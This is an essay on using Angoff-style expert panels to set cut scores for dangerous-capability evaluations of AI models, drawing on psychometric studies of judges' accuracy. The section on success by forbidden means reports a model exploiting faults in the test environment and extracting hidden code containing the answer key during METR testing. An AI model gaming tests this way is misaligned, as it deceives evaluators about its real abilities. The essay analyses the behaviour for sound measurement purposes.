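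Dependence also affects error bars. GPT-6.1 Sol's 42.5% comes from 200 runs, and if these were independent, the 95% margin would be about 7 points either way. Rupawalla instead resampled whole tasks, keeping the eight runs on each together, and got an interval from 25.5% to 59.5%. That wide interval suits a claim about banking work in general, which would involve other tasks. A developer comparing a model with a cut score for the same 25 tasks needs a much narrower interval, because the tasks are fixed and only the run results vary by chance.

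### The model's software, budget and user

Unlike a human candidate, who brings only a pen to the exam, an AI model works through a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. An attempt budget limits how many tries the model gets and how much time or computation it may spend on them.

The scaffold can greatly change a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold that lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. These scores also reflect how few actions the model needs compared with people, so they are not plain success probabilities.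 Even with its reasoning setting switched off, Astra scored 96.7% with the second scaffold, well above its best result with the standard one.

Changing the scaffold can turn a single task from impossible to nearly certain for an AI model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's scaffold, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A judge who knew only the model's name could defend a rating near 0 or near 100%. Readers of results also overlook the scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard scaffold.

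The same model name may cover more than one version. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version with the same name finished it in 6 of 10.

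Part of that gap could be luck. If both versions had the same chance of success, results at least this far apart would still occur about 37% of the time. AISI has better evidence of a real improvement from a second network, which the newer version completed in 3 of 10 runs and the earlier version never completed. Ten runs are too few to estimate the probability precisely, since 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true chance anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

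Both results also depend on a large budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model it tested had completed The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million. The right rating for this task would therefore have been close to zero with a budget of 10 million and perhaps 30% or 60% with 100 million.

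Judges can't adjust for the token budget by a fixed amount, because its effect varies so much between tasks. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on research-level mathematics problems from 1 million to 10 million tokens, success rose by about 12 percentage points on average. On the medical questions, a far larger increase in budget raised success by only 0.3 points. They suggest that large budgets are informative about well-resourced attackers and small ones about attackers with fewer resources. The budget should therefore come from the threat scenario. Since few biologists know what 30 million tokens can accomplish, the organisers may have to show the judges a complete example run.

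In many misuse scenarios, the candidate is the model together with the person using it. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns the help a model gives to people with basic technical backgrounds, so the same model might be dangerous with a chemistry graduate and harmless with someone who can't follow its instructions. Evaluators often replace this person with another AI model, which introduces error. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites research on customer-service tasks in which success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which AI played the customer. Compared with real people, the simulated customers made the tested models look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones. A test with no user can also hide human help. For example, The Last Ones starts after somebody has gained access to the network, which nobody is defending.

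### Success by forbidden means

Even with the system and its budget fixed, people can disagree about what counts as success. METR (2026), a research non-profit, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited.

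METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

Whether a solution that breaks a task's rules should count as success depends on the danger test. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. That ability is useless against a target that contains no answer key, so counting it as success would exaggerate the danger. But if a hacking task prohibits a method that a criminal would use, counting that method as failure would understate the danger. A judge who pictures only honest solutions will give lower probabilities than one who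 pictures any solution that works, even if both are right about the model.

### When one ability number is enough

Psychologists who study tests have long tried to summarise a candidate in a single number. In item response theory, which Jo and Wilson describe as now widely used in AI evaluation, a common version gives each candidate an ability $\theta$ and each item $i$ a difficulty $b_i$ and a weight $a_i$, which states how strongly success depends on that ability. The chance of success is

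$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i\theta - b_i)}}$$

If three tasks have weights of 1 and difficulties of −1, 1 and 3, a model with an ability of 1 has an 88%, 50% and 12% chance of succeeding at them, so its expected score is 1.5. If its ability rises to 2, the chances become 95%, 73% and 27%. As long as the weights are positive, a more able model has a better chance on every task.

This would make a panel's work much easier, because the judges would only have to agree on the borderline model's ability, and each item's success probability would follow from its difficulty. The organisers could also spot a judge who gave the borderline model a better chance on a hard task than on an easy one. As with the Bookmark method, someone would first have to estimate the difficulties from real results, using models with the same scaffold and budget as the model under test.

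A single ability number works best when tasks draw on similar skills and their order of difficulty is roughly the same for all models. Time horizons assume this too, using the time people need for a task as the measure of difficulty. AISI calls time horizons inexact predictors because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and succeed at others that people find hard. It also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, but a single ability number cannot represent the real ones.

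The banking results also conflict with the idea of a single ability scale. GPT-6.1 Sol passed more runs than Grok, so on such a scale it should have had the better chance on every task. Yet Grok passed at least eight tasks that GPT-6.1 Sol failed in all eight runs. Grok might have passed a few of these only once, by luck, though it would be surprising if that were true of all of them. Grok also played the simulated employee throughout, which may have helped it, and Rupawalla considers the differences between the models' overall pass rates on these tasks inconclusive.

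Evaluators can give an AI model a separate ability score for each skill, or record which skills it has. Jo and Wilson describe a statistical model that takes the second approach. In it, a candidate with every skill an item requires succeeds unless it slips, and a candidate missing any of those skills can succeed only by guessing or using a shortcut. This approach fits uneven skill profiles better but can make an average useless.

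Suppose a model can be borderline dangerous by being good at either finding software flaws or deceiving employees. Each type has a 90% chance of success on tasks that need its own skill and 5% on the others. The two types are equally common, so a judge who averages over them gives every task 47.5%, and a suite of 40 tasks gets a cut score of 19. If 30 of the tasks involve software flaws and 10 involve deception, the flaw-finders typically score around 27.5 and the deceivers around 10.5. The threshold would catch nearly all the flaw-finders and miss nearly all the deceivers, even though the judges estimated every probability correctly. A panel that expects such profiles should describe each type separately and set a cut score for each on the tasks that need its skill.

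### A question with one meaning

For a panel on network attacks, the question might read as follows:

> Imagine 100 different AI systems. Each gives a criminal with ordinary IT skills just enough help to take over a small company's network. Each system makes one fresh attempt at this task with the attached software and tools, and may use up to 100 million tokens and 24 hours. A person with ordinary IT skills answers its questions but gives no other help. Nobody tells the system whether its work is correct. The attempt succeeds if the final result passes the attached check. Reading the answer key or tampering with the scoring counts as failure, but any other method that would work against a real company counts as success. How many of the 100 systems would succeed?

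Each imagined system runs once, so the answer reflects both the variation between systems and the luck of a single run. The sum of the answers is still the expected score of a borderline system, as in an exam. The developer has to test its own model with the same software, limits and scoring rules, and should average several runs of the whole suite to reduce the effect of luck.

If the scenario gives the attacker ten attempts, the judges must also estimate how many of the 100 systems would succeed at least once in ten fresh attempts. The organisers can't calculate this from the single-attempt answer. If a judge expects 10 systems to succeed in one attempt each, the number that succeed at least once in ten could be anywhere from 10 to 65.

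## Judges' estimates compared with real examinees' results

Even a perfectly worded question helps only if the judges can answer it. For exams taken by people, researchers can check this directly by comparing the panel's estimate for each item with its empirical difficulty, the share of examinees who got it right.

Researchers have compared estimates by schoolteachers, professional test writers and licensing panels with real examinees' results, and their findings seem contradictory. Some found judges who were off by three percentage points on average, while others concluded that judges aren't accurate enough to rely on. They disagree partly because "accurate" can mean three different things.

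### Order, average and single items

A panel can rank the items correctly from easy to hard, get their average difficulty right, or get each item's difficulty right. The third guarantees the first two, but a panel can get either the order or the average right without the other. In the invented example below, three panels estimate how many borderline examinees will answer each of six questions correctly.

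| Question | Real result | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 60% | 97% | 40% |
| 2 | 75% | 55% | 87% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 72% | 25% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 52% | 85% |
| 5 | 25% | 45% | 37% | 15% |
| 6 | 15% | 40% | 27% | 75% |
| **Cut score** | **3.00** | **3.00** | **3.72** | **3.00** |
| Correlation with real results | | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| Average error per question | | 18 points | 12 points | 35 points |

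Panel A's cut score is exactly right, although its estimate for every question is off by at least 10 percentage points. Panel B ranks the questions correctly and gets the differences in difficulty between them exactly right, but its cut score is 0.72 marks too high. Panel C cannot tell which questions are hard, yet it also sets the correct cut score of 3.00.

The correlation in the table is the usual measure of how well the estimates match the order of the real results. It is 1 when the estimates rise exactly in step with the real results and 0 when there is no such relation. Ricker warns that it does not measure how close the estimates are to the real results, and Panel B shows why.

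For a fixed test that every candidate takes in full, only the total matters, so the estimates of Panels A and C are good enough. Irwin, Plake and Impara (2000), in *Validity of Item Performance Estimates from an Angoff Standard Setting Study*, call the accuracy of the item estimates crucial to the validity of the pass mark, which is too strict for a fixed test but true once the test changes. If the examiners dropped the three easiest questions, borderline examinees would average 0.80 marks, but Panel A's cut score would be 1.35 and Panel C's 1.75. Panel B's estimates would still be 12 points too high on each question, which the examiners could correct after seeing real results for a few questions.

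A small bias in the same direction on every item can distort a cut score more than larger errors that vary in direction, because the varied errors mostly cancel when the estimates are added up. Suppose a panel rates 40 items and is typically off by 20 percentage points on each, too high on some and too low on others without any pattern. The total is then typically off by 0.2 × √40, or about 1.3 marks. If the panel were instead only 5 percentage points too high on every item, the total would be 2 marks too high.

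### Teachers who knew their students

Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, tested judges under favourable conditions by asking 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own students, 724 in all, would do on each item of a district-wide 50-item science test. The teachers were more accurate about the whole group than about the borderline students, but not very accurate about either.

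This result is worrying because most Angoff judges know far less about their candidates, and a panel for a licensing exam may never have met any of them. Impara and Plake concluded that if judges can't estimate item performance, the validity of a standard based on their estimates is questionable. Bramley (2020), in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, cites their work for a milder conclusion, that experts struggle to estimate the absolute level of borderline performance but are better at ranking items by difficulty.

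### Judges who got the average right

Goodwin (1999), in *Relations between observed item difficulty levels and Angoff minimum passing levels*, found nearly the opposite. According to Ricker, the mean difference between her judges' estimates and the real success rates of borderline examinees was only 0.03. That is three marks on a 100-item test. Goodwin classed 61% of the estimates for this group as accurate. For all examinees, the judges' estimates were 0.12 too high on average, and 61% were overestimates.

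The estimates from Goodwin's panel added up to nearly the correct total, but they were at best a rough guide to which items were harder. They correlated 0.55 with the real results of borderline examinees and 0.51 with those of all examinees. A correlation of 0.55 means that the estimates account for about 30% of the variation in difficulty between items.

If judges overestimate examinees in general by 0.12 but are off by only 0.03 for the borderline group, they must overestimate the difference between the two groups by 0.09 to 0.15. Their accurate borderline average may then come from two errors that happened to cancel, with judges overestimating both how easy the questions are and how weak a borderline candidate is. Another panel might make only one of these errors and so estimate the borderline group less accurately.

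Any such result also depends on how the researchers identify the borderline examinees. Suppose they choose people who scored close to the panel's own cut score. If the cut score is 60%, these people got about 60% of the items right by definition, and the panel's estimates also average 60%, so the averages would match even if the panel had guessed. Matching averages are convincing evidence only if researchers identify the borderline group by some other means, such as grades in other exams. Ricker notes that results for borderline candidates alone are often unavailable.

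Ricker reports that Plake and Impara (2001) had results similar to Goodwin's. But Ricker also lists three papers in which judges had difficulty with the task: Impara and Plake's 1998 experiment, a 1991 paper by Fehrmann, Woehr and Arthur, and a 1994 paper by Norcini. Norcini's evidence is weaker because it relies on what judges said about predicting borderline performance, and people can find a task hard and still do it well.

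### Agreement without accuracy

*Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics* (Bejar, 1983) describes the most thorough attempt to train judges. Four test developers at ETS, with between 3 and 20 years of experience, estimated how difficult multiple-choice questions on written English would be for students in general, rather than for a borderline candidate. The real figures came from random samples of nearly 2,000 students.

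In three sessions of three hours each, the judges wrote down an estimate of an item's difficulty, compared and discussed their estimates, and rated the item again. They then saw its real difficulty and tried to explain why they had been wrong. Their combined estimates still correlated less than 0.50 with real difficulty. Bejar added four more three-hour sessions, each on particular kinds of language error, and gave the judges the average difficulty of items testing each kind. The judges found the exercise professionally useful but frustrating, and couldn't work out why items testing the same error differed in difficulty.

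In a final session, the judges discussed and rated 100 new items. By then they agreed closely, with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.91 for the two sets of 50. Reliability measures how consistently the judges rate the same items, and 1 is perfect. But their ratings fell far short of the correlation with real results that Bejar wanted, which was about 0.80, roughly the correlation between two measurements of the same items' difficulty on different occasions. On all the items together, the judges did better than a simple rule that gave each item the average difficulty of its error type, but on sentence-correction items the rule did slightly better.

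Bejar's figures suggest that even a fairly large panel wouldn't reach the target, although he thought one might in principle. Adding judges averages out their disagreements, and these judges hardly disagreed. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability estimates what an unlimited panel of similar judges would achieve. With a reliability of 0.91 or more, that raises the correlation by at most 5%. The judges shared the same mistakes, and Bejar suspected this was partly because they relied on the same averages.

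Hoffman and colleagues (2010) had better results with a rating scale that displayed test items of known difficulty as reference points. The panel's average estimates correlated between 0.65 and 0.73 with real difficulty, and their reliability was 0.73. By the same calculation, a panel of unlimited size would reach correlations between 0.76 and 0.85, so adding judges would have helped somewhat. But the judges had help from real data on the reference items, which a panel for a brand-new test doesn't have.

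Judges' accuracy also depends on the kind of item. Bejar cites studies going back to 1947 in which raters accurately ranked mathematics items by difficulty, and suggests that the operation needed to solve such an item largely determines how hard it is. Many more things can make a question about written English hard, such as the sentence around the error.

### The pull towards the middle

Judges tend to rate hard items too easy and easy items too hard, so their estimates bunch near the middle of the scale, as Panel A's do. Shepard and colleagues noticed this in the 1990s in ratings for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American survey of what pupils know. Wyse (2018), in *Rounding in Angoff Ratings*, cites their analyses and several later ones. Bramley cites evidence from as far back as 1953.

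Wyse measured how much judges' estimates bunched together on four panels that set pass marks for medical imaging exams. The judges trained for half a day, including practice, and then rated every item once without discussion. Wyse used the Rasch model to calculate how often an examinee exactly at each panel's pass mark would solve each item. He then compared the standard deviation of these calculated success rates with that of the panel's estimates. A ratio of 1 would mean no bunching.

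| Panel | Correlation with calculated success rates | Calculated spread divided by judges' spread | Ratio that uncertainty would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 9 judges | 0.56 | 2.51 | 1.79 |
| 200 items, 12 judges | 0.54 | 2.78 | 1.85 |
| 146 items, 10 judges | 0.65 | 2.61 | 1.54 |
| 174 items, 11 judges | 0.77 | 2.05 | 1.30 |

When the calculated success rates of two items differed by 10 percentage points, the panels' estimates typically differed by only 2 to 4.

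Some bunching is sensible, because a judge who can't tell whether an item is hard should rate it near the average. If estimates have a correlation of $r$ with the true values, their errors are smallest when their spread is $r$ times the real spread. The ratio of real spread to estimated spread is then $1/r$, which is shown in the last column of the table. All four panels bunched their estimates more than that, by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7.

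Averaging may explain part of why judges' estimates are higher than examinees' results. Suppose one judge notices that a question uses an unfamiliar scanner, and another that two of the wrong answers are tempting. Each lowers their estimate from 60% to 50%, so the average is 50%, but a judge who knew both facts would have given a lower estimate.

The judges' use of round numbers doesn't seem to cause the bunching in their ratings. They could use any whole percentage, but about 91% of their ratings ended in 0 or 5. When Wyse rounded all the ratings to the nearest 5 or 10 points, the bunching and the cut scores hardly changed.

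Wyse calculated the success rates at each panel's own cut score, so his comparison can't test whether the total was right. The success rates are also predictions from the Rasch model, which assumes that success depends equally strongly on ability for every item. But the same pattern appears in too many other data sets to be only a product of the model.

If easy and hard items balance, the pull towards the middle does not change the total. If most items are easy, it makes the cut score too low. If most are hard, it makes the cut score too high, so a danger threshold for a suite of hard AI tasks would let some dangerous models through. Bramley describes a correction, proposed by Humphry and colleagues in 2014, that stretches the estimates away from 50%. It assumes that judges are unbiased about items that half the borderline candidates would solve. On a 40-item test where a panel's estimates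 average 70%, a stretch of 1.5 would raise the cut score from 28 to 32. Bramley finds the assumption reasonably plausible but wants evidence for it. If the judges are instead unbiased at 70%, the original cut score of 28 was correct.

The same effect may also occur across whole exams. McLachlan, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*, identified borderline students at a British medical school from their results across a whole year. They then fitted a curve that predicts how many of these students will answer an item correctly from how many of the whole year group do. If 80% of all students answer correctly, the curve predicts that 66% of borderline students will, and if 50% do, it predicts 35%. At 20%, the rate expected from blind guessing among five options, the two groups are about equal.

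McLachlan and colleagues applied the curve to 26 earlier exams for which panels had set Angoff pass marks. On average, the two methods failed similar shares of students, 15.1% for Angoff and 14.1% for the curve. But the Angoff failure rate varied much more from exam to exam, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points against the curve's 5.8, and it fell more steeply as the average score rose. This would happen if panels don't fully recognise how easy an easy exam is and set its pass mark too low. Stronger year groups would produce the same pattern, though McLachlan and colleagues argue that medical students vary less from year to year than their exams do.

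### An impossible task or untrained judges?

According to Ricker, two measurement researchers criticized the Angoff method in the 1990s for demanding too much of judges. Berk called picturing a group of minimally competent examinees a "nearly impossible cognitive task", and Shepard claimed that the process exceeds what the human mind can handle. A judge has to keep the same imagined person in mind through perhaps 200 items and, for each one, estimate what that person knows, how tempting the wrong answers are, and how many of a hundred such people would answer incorrectly.

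Plake and Impara wrote in 2001 that the poor results of their 1998 experiment were probably due to a lack of training and practice. Their motive is less suspect because they were explaining away their own finding, but Ricker presents the explanation as a hypothesis.

Quek's thesis provides direct evidence that training helps. Quek trained one group of teachers to estimate item statistics and left another group untrained. Every teacher also received ten items of known difficulty as a guide. The trained teachers estimated difficulty more accurately, so the training helped beyond what the reference items provided. It did not help them estimate how well an item separates strong candidates from weak ones.

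Bejar's experiment is the main evidence that training isn't enough. His judges were professionals who had 21 hours of practice with immediate feedback and didn't have to picture a borderline candidate. They still fell well short of his target. A defender of the method could answer that written English is an unusually hard subject and that Bejar set a demanding target, since he wanted estimates good enough to replace trials with real students. But few panels will get as much training as his. Wyse's panels had half a day and bunched their estimates heavily.

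Feedback doesn't reliably stop judges' ratings from bunching near the middle. *A Method for Detecting Regression of Hard and Easy Item Angoff Ratings* (Wyse and Babcock, 2019) examined a panel that rated its items twice, with feedback in between. Virtually all the judges improved by the older measures of rating quality, so an organiser who looked only at those would have thought the problem solved. But the ratio of spreads, together with a plot of each judge's ratings against the expected success rates, could still identify judges whose second ratings appeared too close to the middle.

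Berk and Shepard are therefore mostly right about single items. Judges can learn something about difficulty, but none in these experiments estimated item after item with much precision. Goodwin's panel still came close to the total, although its ordering of the items by difficulty was mediocre. Whether another panel would do as well depends on the bias its judges share. Comparing their estimates with real results would reveal that bias, but adding judges or getting closer agreement would not.

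### How a handful of examinees compares

Bramley simulated how typical judging errors affect a cut score. He used two real sets of questions worth 60 marks each, with a known cut score on one, and tested how accurately judges could find the equivalent score on the other. When the judges' estimates had a correlation of 0.6 with real difficulty, which he considers representative of published Angoff studies, the typical error was a little over 2 marks. The cut score was within one mark of the correct score about half the time and off by at least three marks about a quarter of the time. A correlation of 0.9, which he calls very optimistic, roughly halved the typical error.

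Actual results from 90 randomly chosen examinees per test gave errors of 1.5 to 1.8 marks, between those two. When the 90 came from only three schools, the results were slightly worse than those of the judges at 0.6, because pupils at one school tend to resemble one another. Bramley points out that the simulation also makes the judges look better than they would in practice. It assumes that their estimates have the right average and spread apart from random error, so it leaves out both general optimism and the pull towards the middle.

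Far fewer examinees are enough if the aim is only to find out which items are harder than others. Bramley reports that difficulty estimates from fewer than ten examinees can correlate better with the true values than experts' estimates do. This is less surprising than it sounds. Take a test on which the average item has a success rate of 50% and the standard deviation between items is 20 points. The share of $n$ examinees who solve each item then has an expected correlation with the true success rates of about

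$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.04 + 0.21/n}}$$

The 0.04 is the real variance between items (0.2 squared), and 0.21 is the average chance variance when one person attempts an item. One examinee gives a correlation of 0.40, three give 0.60 and ten give 0.81. On such a test, three ordinary students would be as informative about the items' order of difficulty as Bramley's typical panel, and ten would match the target that Bejar's judges missed after seven sessions.

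Results from ten students can correct the panel's view of how hard the items are, but they can't replace the panel because they don't show which students are borderline. The same holds for AI tasks, which evaluators could try on several existing models before the judges meet. Ten runs of one model would be a poor substitute for ten examinees, because all ten would share that model's strengths and gaps.

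AI tools, like experts, tend to underestimate how difficult questions are for human examinees. In 2025, leading chatbots and human raters both judged multiple-choice reading questions to be easier than examinees found them. A person or program that sees the right answer at once may not notice how attractive the wrong ones are.

### Ranking instead of rating

If judges are better at ranking items by difficulty than at estimating how difficult each one is, it makes sense to ask them only for rankings. In *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments*, Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014) attribute experts' disappointing record to the usual practice of rating each item separately. They asked judges from different backgrounds to rank sets of seven mathematics items from the SAT, the American college admission test, by difficulty. The judges were reasonably successful, with little variation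 between judges or between areas of mathematics. In simulations, relatively few such comparisons could produce estimates that correlate highly with true difficulty.

Bejar's review of the older studies suggests that mathematics is a favourable subject for judging item difficulty. In other subjects, judges' rankings have sometimes matched real difficulty only weakly. The choice of items can also produce a high correlation between judged and real difficulty. Adding a few obviously easy items, such as simple addition on a calculus test, raises the correlation without making the judges better at telling similar items apart.

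A trial by the Cambridge exam board, *Standard maintaining by expert judgement using the rank ordering method*, turned judges' rankings of question difficulty into cut scores for two vocational tests, one of them for road haulage and passenger transport managers. Both tests normally use Angoff panels. The judges received packs of four questions, two from each of two exam sessions, and ranked the questions in each pack by difficulty for candidates in general. Because every pack mixed the two sessions, a Rasch model could place all the questions on one scale of perceived difficulty, and the examiners could carry the pass mark over from one session to the other.

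This spares judges from imagining a borderline candidate, but only because an earlier test already had a pass mark. Without an earlier pass mark, judges need some items with a known success rate among borderline candidates. If 60% of borderline candidates solve one such item and 40% solve another, a new item that judges consistently rank between them should get a rating of about 50%. A ranking without such items can't set the pass mark, because the order would be the same whether the pass mark was 10 or 30.

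## Experiments on what moves judges' estimates

Comparing a panel's estimates with examinees' results shows the size of the errors but not how to reduce them. Researchers have therefore varied one part of the exercise, such as the information the judges receive or the question they answer, and measured how the ratings changed. Much of this work comes from the National Board of Medical Examiners, an American organisation that tests doctors.

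### Discussion and real results

In 1990 Busch and Jaeger studied the two usual additions to the basic Angoff method, discussion and examinees' results, on panels for the National Teacher Examinations. Ricker reports that after the judges saw how hard the items really were, their estimates matched real difficulty better and agreed better with one another. Peabody (2014), in *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges*, adds that the match with real difficulty improved only after the judges saw the results. Two later medical experiments that he reviews also found that discussion brought the judges' estimates closer to one another but no closer to the items' real difficulty.

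In *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* (Novaković, 2008), seven judges working at home rated two short multiple-choice tests for fitness instructors, then attended two meetings on the same day. At the first meeting they only discussed the items. At the second they also saw the percentage of all candidates who had answered each item correctly. Based on existing item statistics, the right pass mark was 18 for both tests.

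| | Test 1: discussion only | Test 2: discussion and data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates changed per judge | 5.1 of 27 | 11.3 of 28 |
| Rank correlation with borderline candidates' results, before the meeting | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| The same, after the meeting | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Panel's pass mark, before the meeting | 21 | 20 |
| Panel's pass mark, after the meeting | 21 | 19 |

The data helped the judges put the items in order but lowered the pass mark by only one mark. The chair had told the judges that the data described all candidates and that they had no reason to match it, and they apparently took this seriously.

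The gain in accuracy is probably smaller than it looks. The judges' first estimates, made before they saw any data, were much better on the second test, so the two tests were not equally hard to judge. The judges also saw results from a group that included the borderline candidates, so a judge could get closer to the right answer by copying those results.

In a 1988 study by Norcini, Shea and Kanya, which Ricker summarises, judges used data about 25% of the time, and the average change in their estimates was small. They tended to revise their estimates for items they had first rated as very easy or very hard. Such revisions would do little to correct the more common mistake in Wyse's panels, where judges placed easy and hard items too close to the middle.

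### Judges who received false data

If judges weigh data against their own expertise, they should resist data that are wrong. *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise* (Clauser, Mee and Baldwin, 2009) tested this on a medical licensing examination. For each item, the judges saw how examinees in each tenth of the score range had done and how many had chosen each wrong answer. The researchers had falsified the data for about half the items.

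Peabody describes two studies in which researchers altered the performance data that judges saw. In the first, they randomly raised or lowered an item's success rate by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 standard deviations. In the second, they replaced an item's whole set of results with that of another item. In both studies, the judges changed their ratings substantially whether the data were true or false, and the size of their revisions does not suggest that they noticed the false data.

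The earlier judges may have had no reason to be suspicious. Mee, Clauser and Margolis (2013), in *The Impact of Process Instructions on Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data*, therefore told three new panels that some of the data were wrong, without identifying the items. These judges relied on the data less, but they discounted true and false data about equally, so the warning did not make them better at detecting errors.

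A formula error created a more extreme test in an online exercise that Peabody analysed. In the exercise, 46 physicians, each working alone, rated 120 questions for a certification exam. After rating a question, they were supposed to see the share of borderline candidates who would answer it correctly, but an inverted formula showed 80% as 20%. Six judges followed the false figures closely, and their final ratings correlated with those figures at between 0.65 and 0.94. Peabody concludes that the others ignored the figures almost entirely.

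That overstates how well the judges resisted the false figures. For 36 of the 46, the correlation between their estimates and the false figures rose by at least 0.1. Still, the average correlation reached only 0.21, so most did resist. Peabody suggests that judges follow moderately wrong data but reject absurd data. This is plausible, but his exercise had no control group, and his judges, unlike the earlier ones, worked without discussion.

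His data can't show how good the physicians' unaided judgment was. Their initial ratings had almost no relation to the questions' actual difficulty, but each judge saw a false figure after every question, so earlier false figures may have influenced every rating after a judge's first.

### The old pass mark inside the data

Those physicians should have seen the item's conditional p-value. Peabody uses the Rasch model to calculate it from the item's difficulty and the ability that corresponds to an existing pass mark.

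Suppose three items have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2. If the existing pass mark corresponds to an ability of 1, the judges see 73%, 50% and 27%, which add up to 1.5 marks. If an earlier board had set the pass mark at an ability of 0, they would see 50%, 27% and 12%, or about 0.9 marks. The examinees and their answers are the same in both cases. A judge who copies the figures reproduces the old pass mark, and a researcher who checks the ratings against the same figures will call that judge accurate.

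Results for all examinees, or for each tenth of them, do not contain a pass mark in this way. *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores* (Margolis, 2011) examined 18 medical licensing panels that had received performance data. Every panel's cut score changed significantly and the judges moved closer together, but some cut scores rose and others fell. Margolis takes this as a sign that judges weren't just adjusting their ratings to fit the data. This is weak evidence, because copying the data would also move cut scores in both directions if some panels started too strict and others too lenient.

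### When the judge gets the item wrong

A judge's own knowledge also affects the ratings. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) asked judges to answer 45 items and then rate them. They gave significantly lower ratings to the items they had answered incorrectly.

*Effect of Content Knowledge on Angoff-Style Standard Setting Judgments* (Margolis, Mee and colleagues, 2016) found that judges' ratings differed significantly depending on whether they had answered the item correctly, even after allowing for how difficult they perceived the item to be and how strict each judge was. Difficulty matters here because hard items cause more wrong answers and should also get lower ratings, so the two would go together even if every judge were objective.

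This probably happens because judges use their own difficulty with a question to estimate the candidate's. They can tell whether they just struggled with it more easily than they can imagine how hard a hundred other people would find it. Suppose a heart specialist last thought about skin infections twenty years ago and fails an item on them. She rates it 50%, while a colleague who knew the answer rates it 65%. The borderline candidate may have studied skin infections last month. Both judges are estimating that same candidate's chance of answering correctly, so at least one must be wrong.

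Her wrong answer is some evidence that the item is hard, and she is right to consider it. But she is one person with an unusual education, and the panel could get better evidence by asking how many judges failed the item.

In their second study, Margolis and colleagues gave judges the correct answers to test whether this had the same effect as knowing them, and the ratings did not change. This mildly eases the concern that an answer key makes items look too easy, but it also means that a key can't make up for missing expertise.

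A broad exam will contain items outside almost any judge's field. *The Effect of Rating Unfamiliar Items on Angoff Passing Scores* (Clauser, Hambleton and Baldwin, 2016) compared judges' ratings of typical items with their ratings of items whose content they had called unfamiliar. (Jerome Clauser is a different researcher from Brian Clauser, who led the false-data experiment.) The unfamiliar items seemed artificially difficult and got systematically lower ratings. In an earlier conference paper, Clauser and Hambleton (2014) concluded that requiring judges to rate every item can lower the passing score. If a judge rating 40 items finds 10 of them unfamiliar and rates each of those 12 percentage points too low, that judge's cut score falls by 1.2 marks.

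A panel could let judges skip such items, but then only specialists would rate them. Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017) point out in *Angoff anchor statements* that specialists may expect every candidate to know the answer to a question in their own speciality. Letting judges skip items freely could therefore replace ratings that are too low with ratings that are too high.

Judges also respond less to data on questions they have just answered correctly, because they trust their own sense of how hard those questions are. Peabody's physicians changed their ratings by an average of 6.7 points when they had answered the question wrongly and 5.5 points when they had answered correctly. The difference is small but in the same direction as in the other studies.

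### Giving judges the same candidate to picture

Judges on a panel disagree partly because they are picturing different people. Frame-of-reference training, a technique from staff appraisal, is meant to prevent this. The raters learn a common description of each level of performance, practise on examples, and compare their ratings with an agreed standard. Fehrmann, Woehr and Arthur applied it to the Angoff method in 1991. Ricker expects training and a clear definition of minimal competence to improve any Angoff exercise.

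In practice the training is often much simpler. Peabody's physicians attended a 30-to-45-minute online session, where they thought of a doctor they knew who lacked the knowledge for certification, and then of one who was barely qualified. Novaković's chair described the borderline candidate as someone who would pass on a good day and fail on a bad one, and suggested that the judges think of students they had taught. Because the judges draw on people they know, each has a vivid picture of a different person.

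Two judges who imagine exactly the same doctor may still have no idea whether she knows the dose of a particular drug. Training that gives judges a shared picture should therefore reduce disagreement more than error. Bejar's test developers agreed almost perfectly and were still often wrong. Quek's trained teachers did become more accurate, but they were learning to estimate item difficulty itself.

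### Importance instead of difficulty

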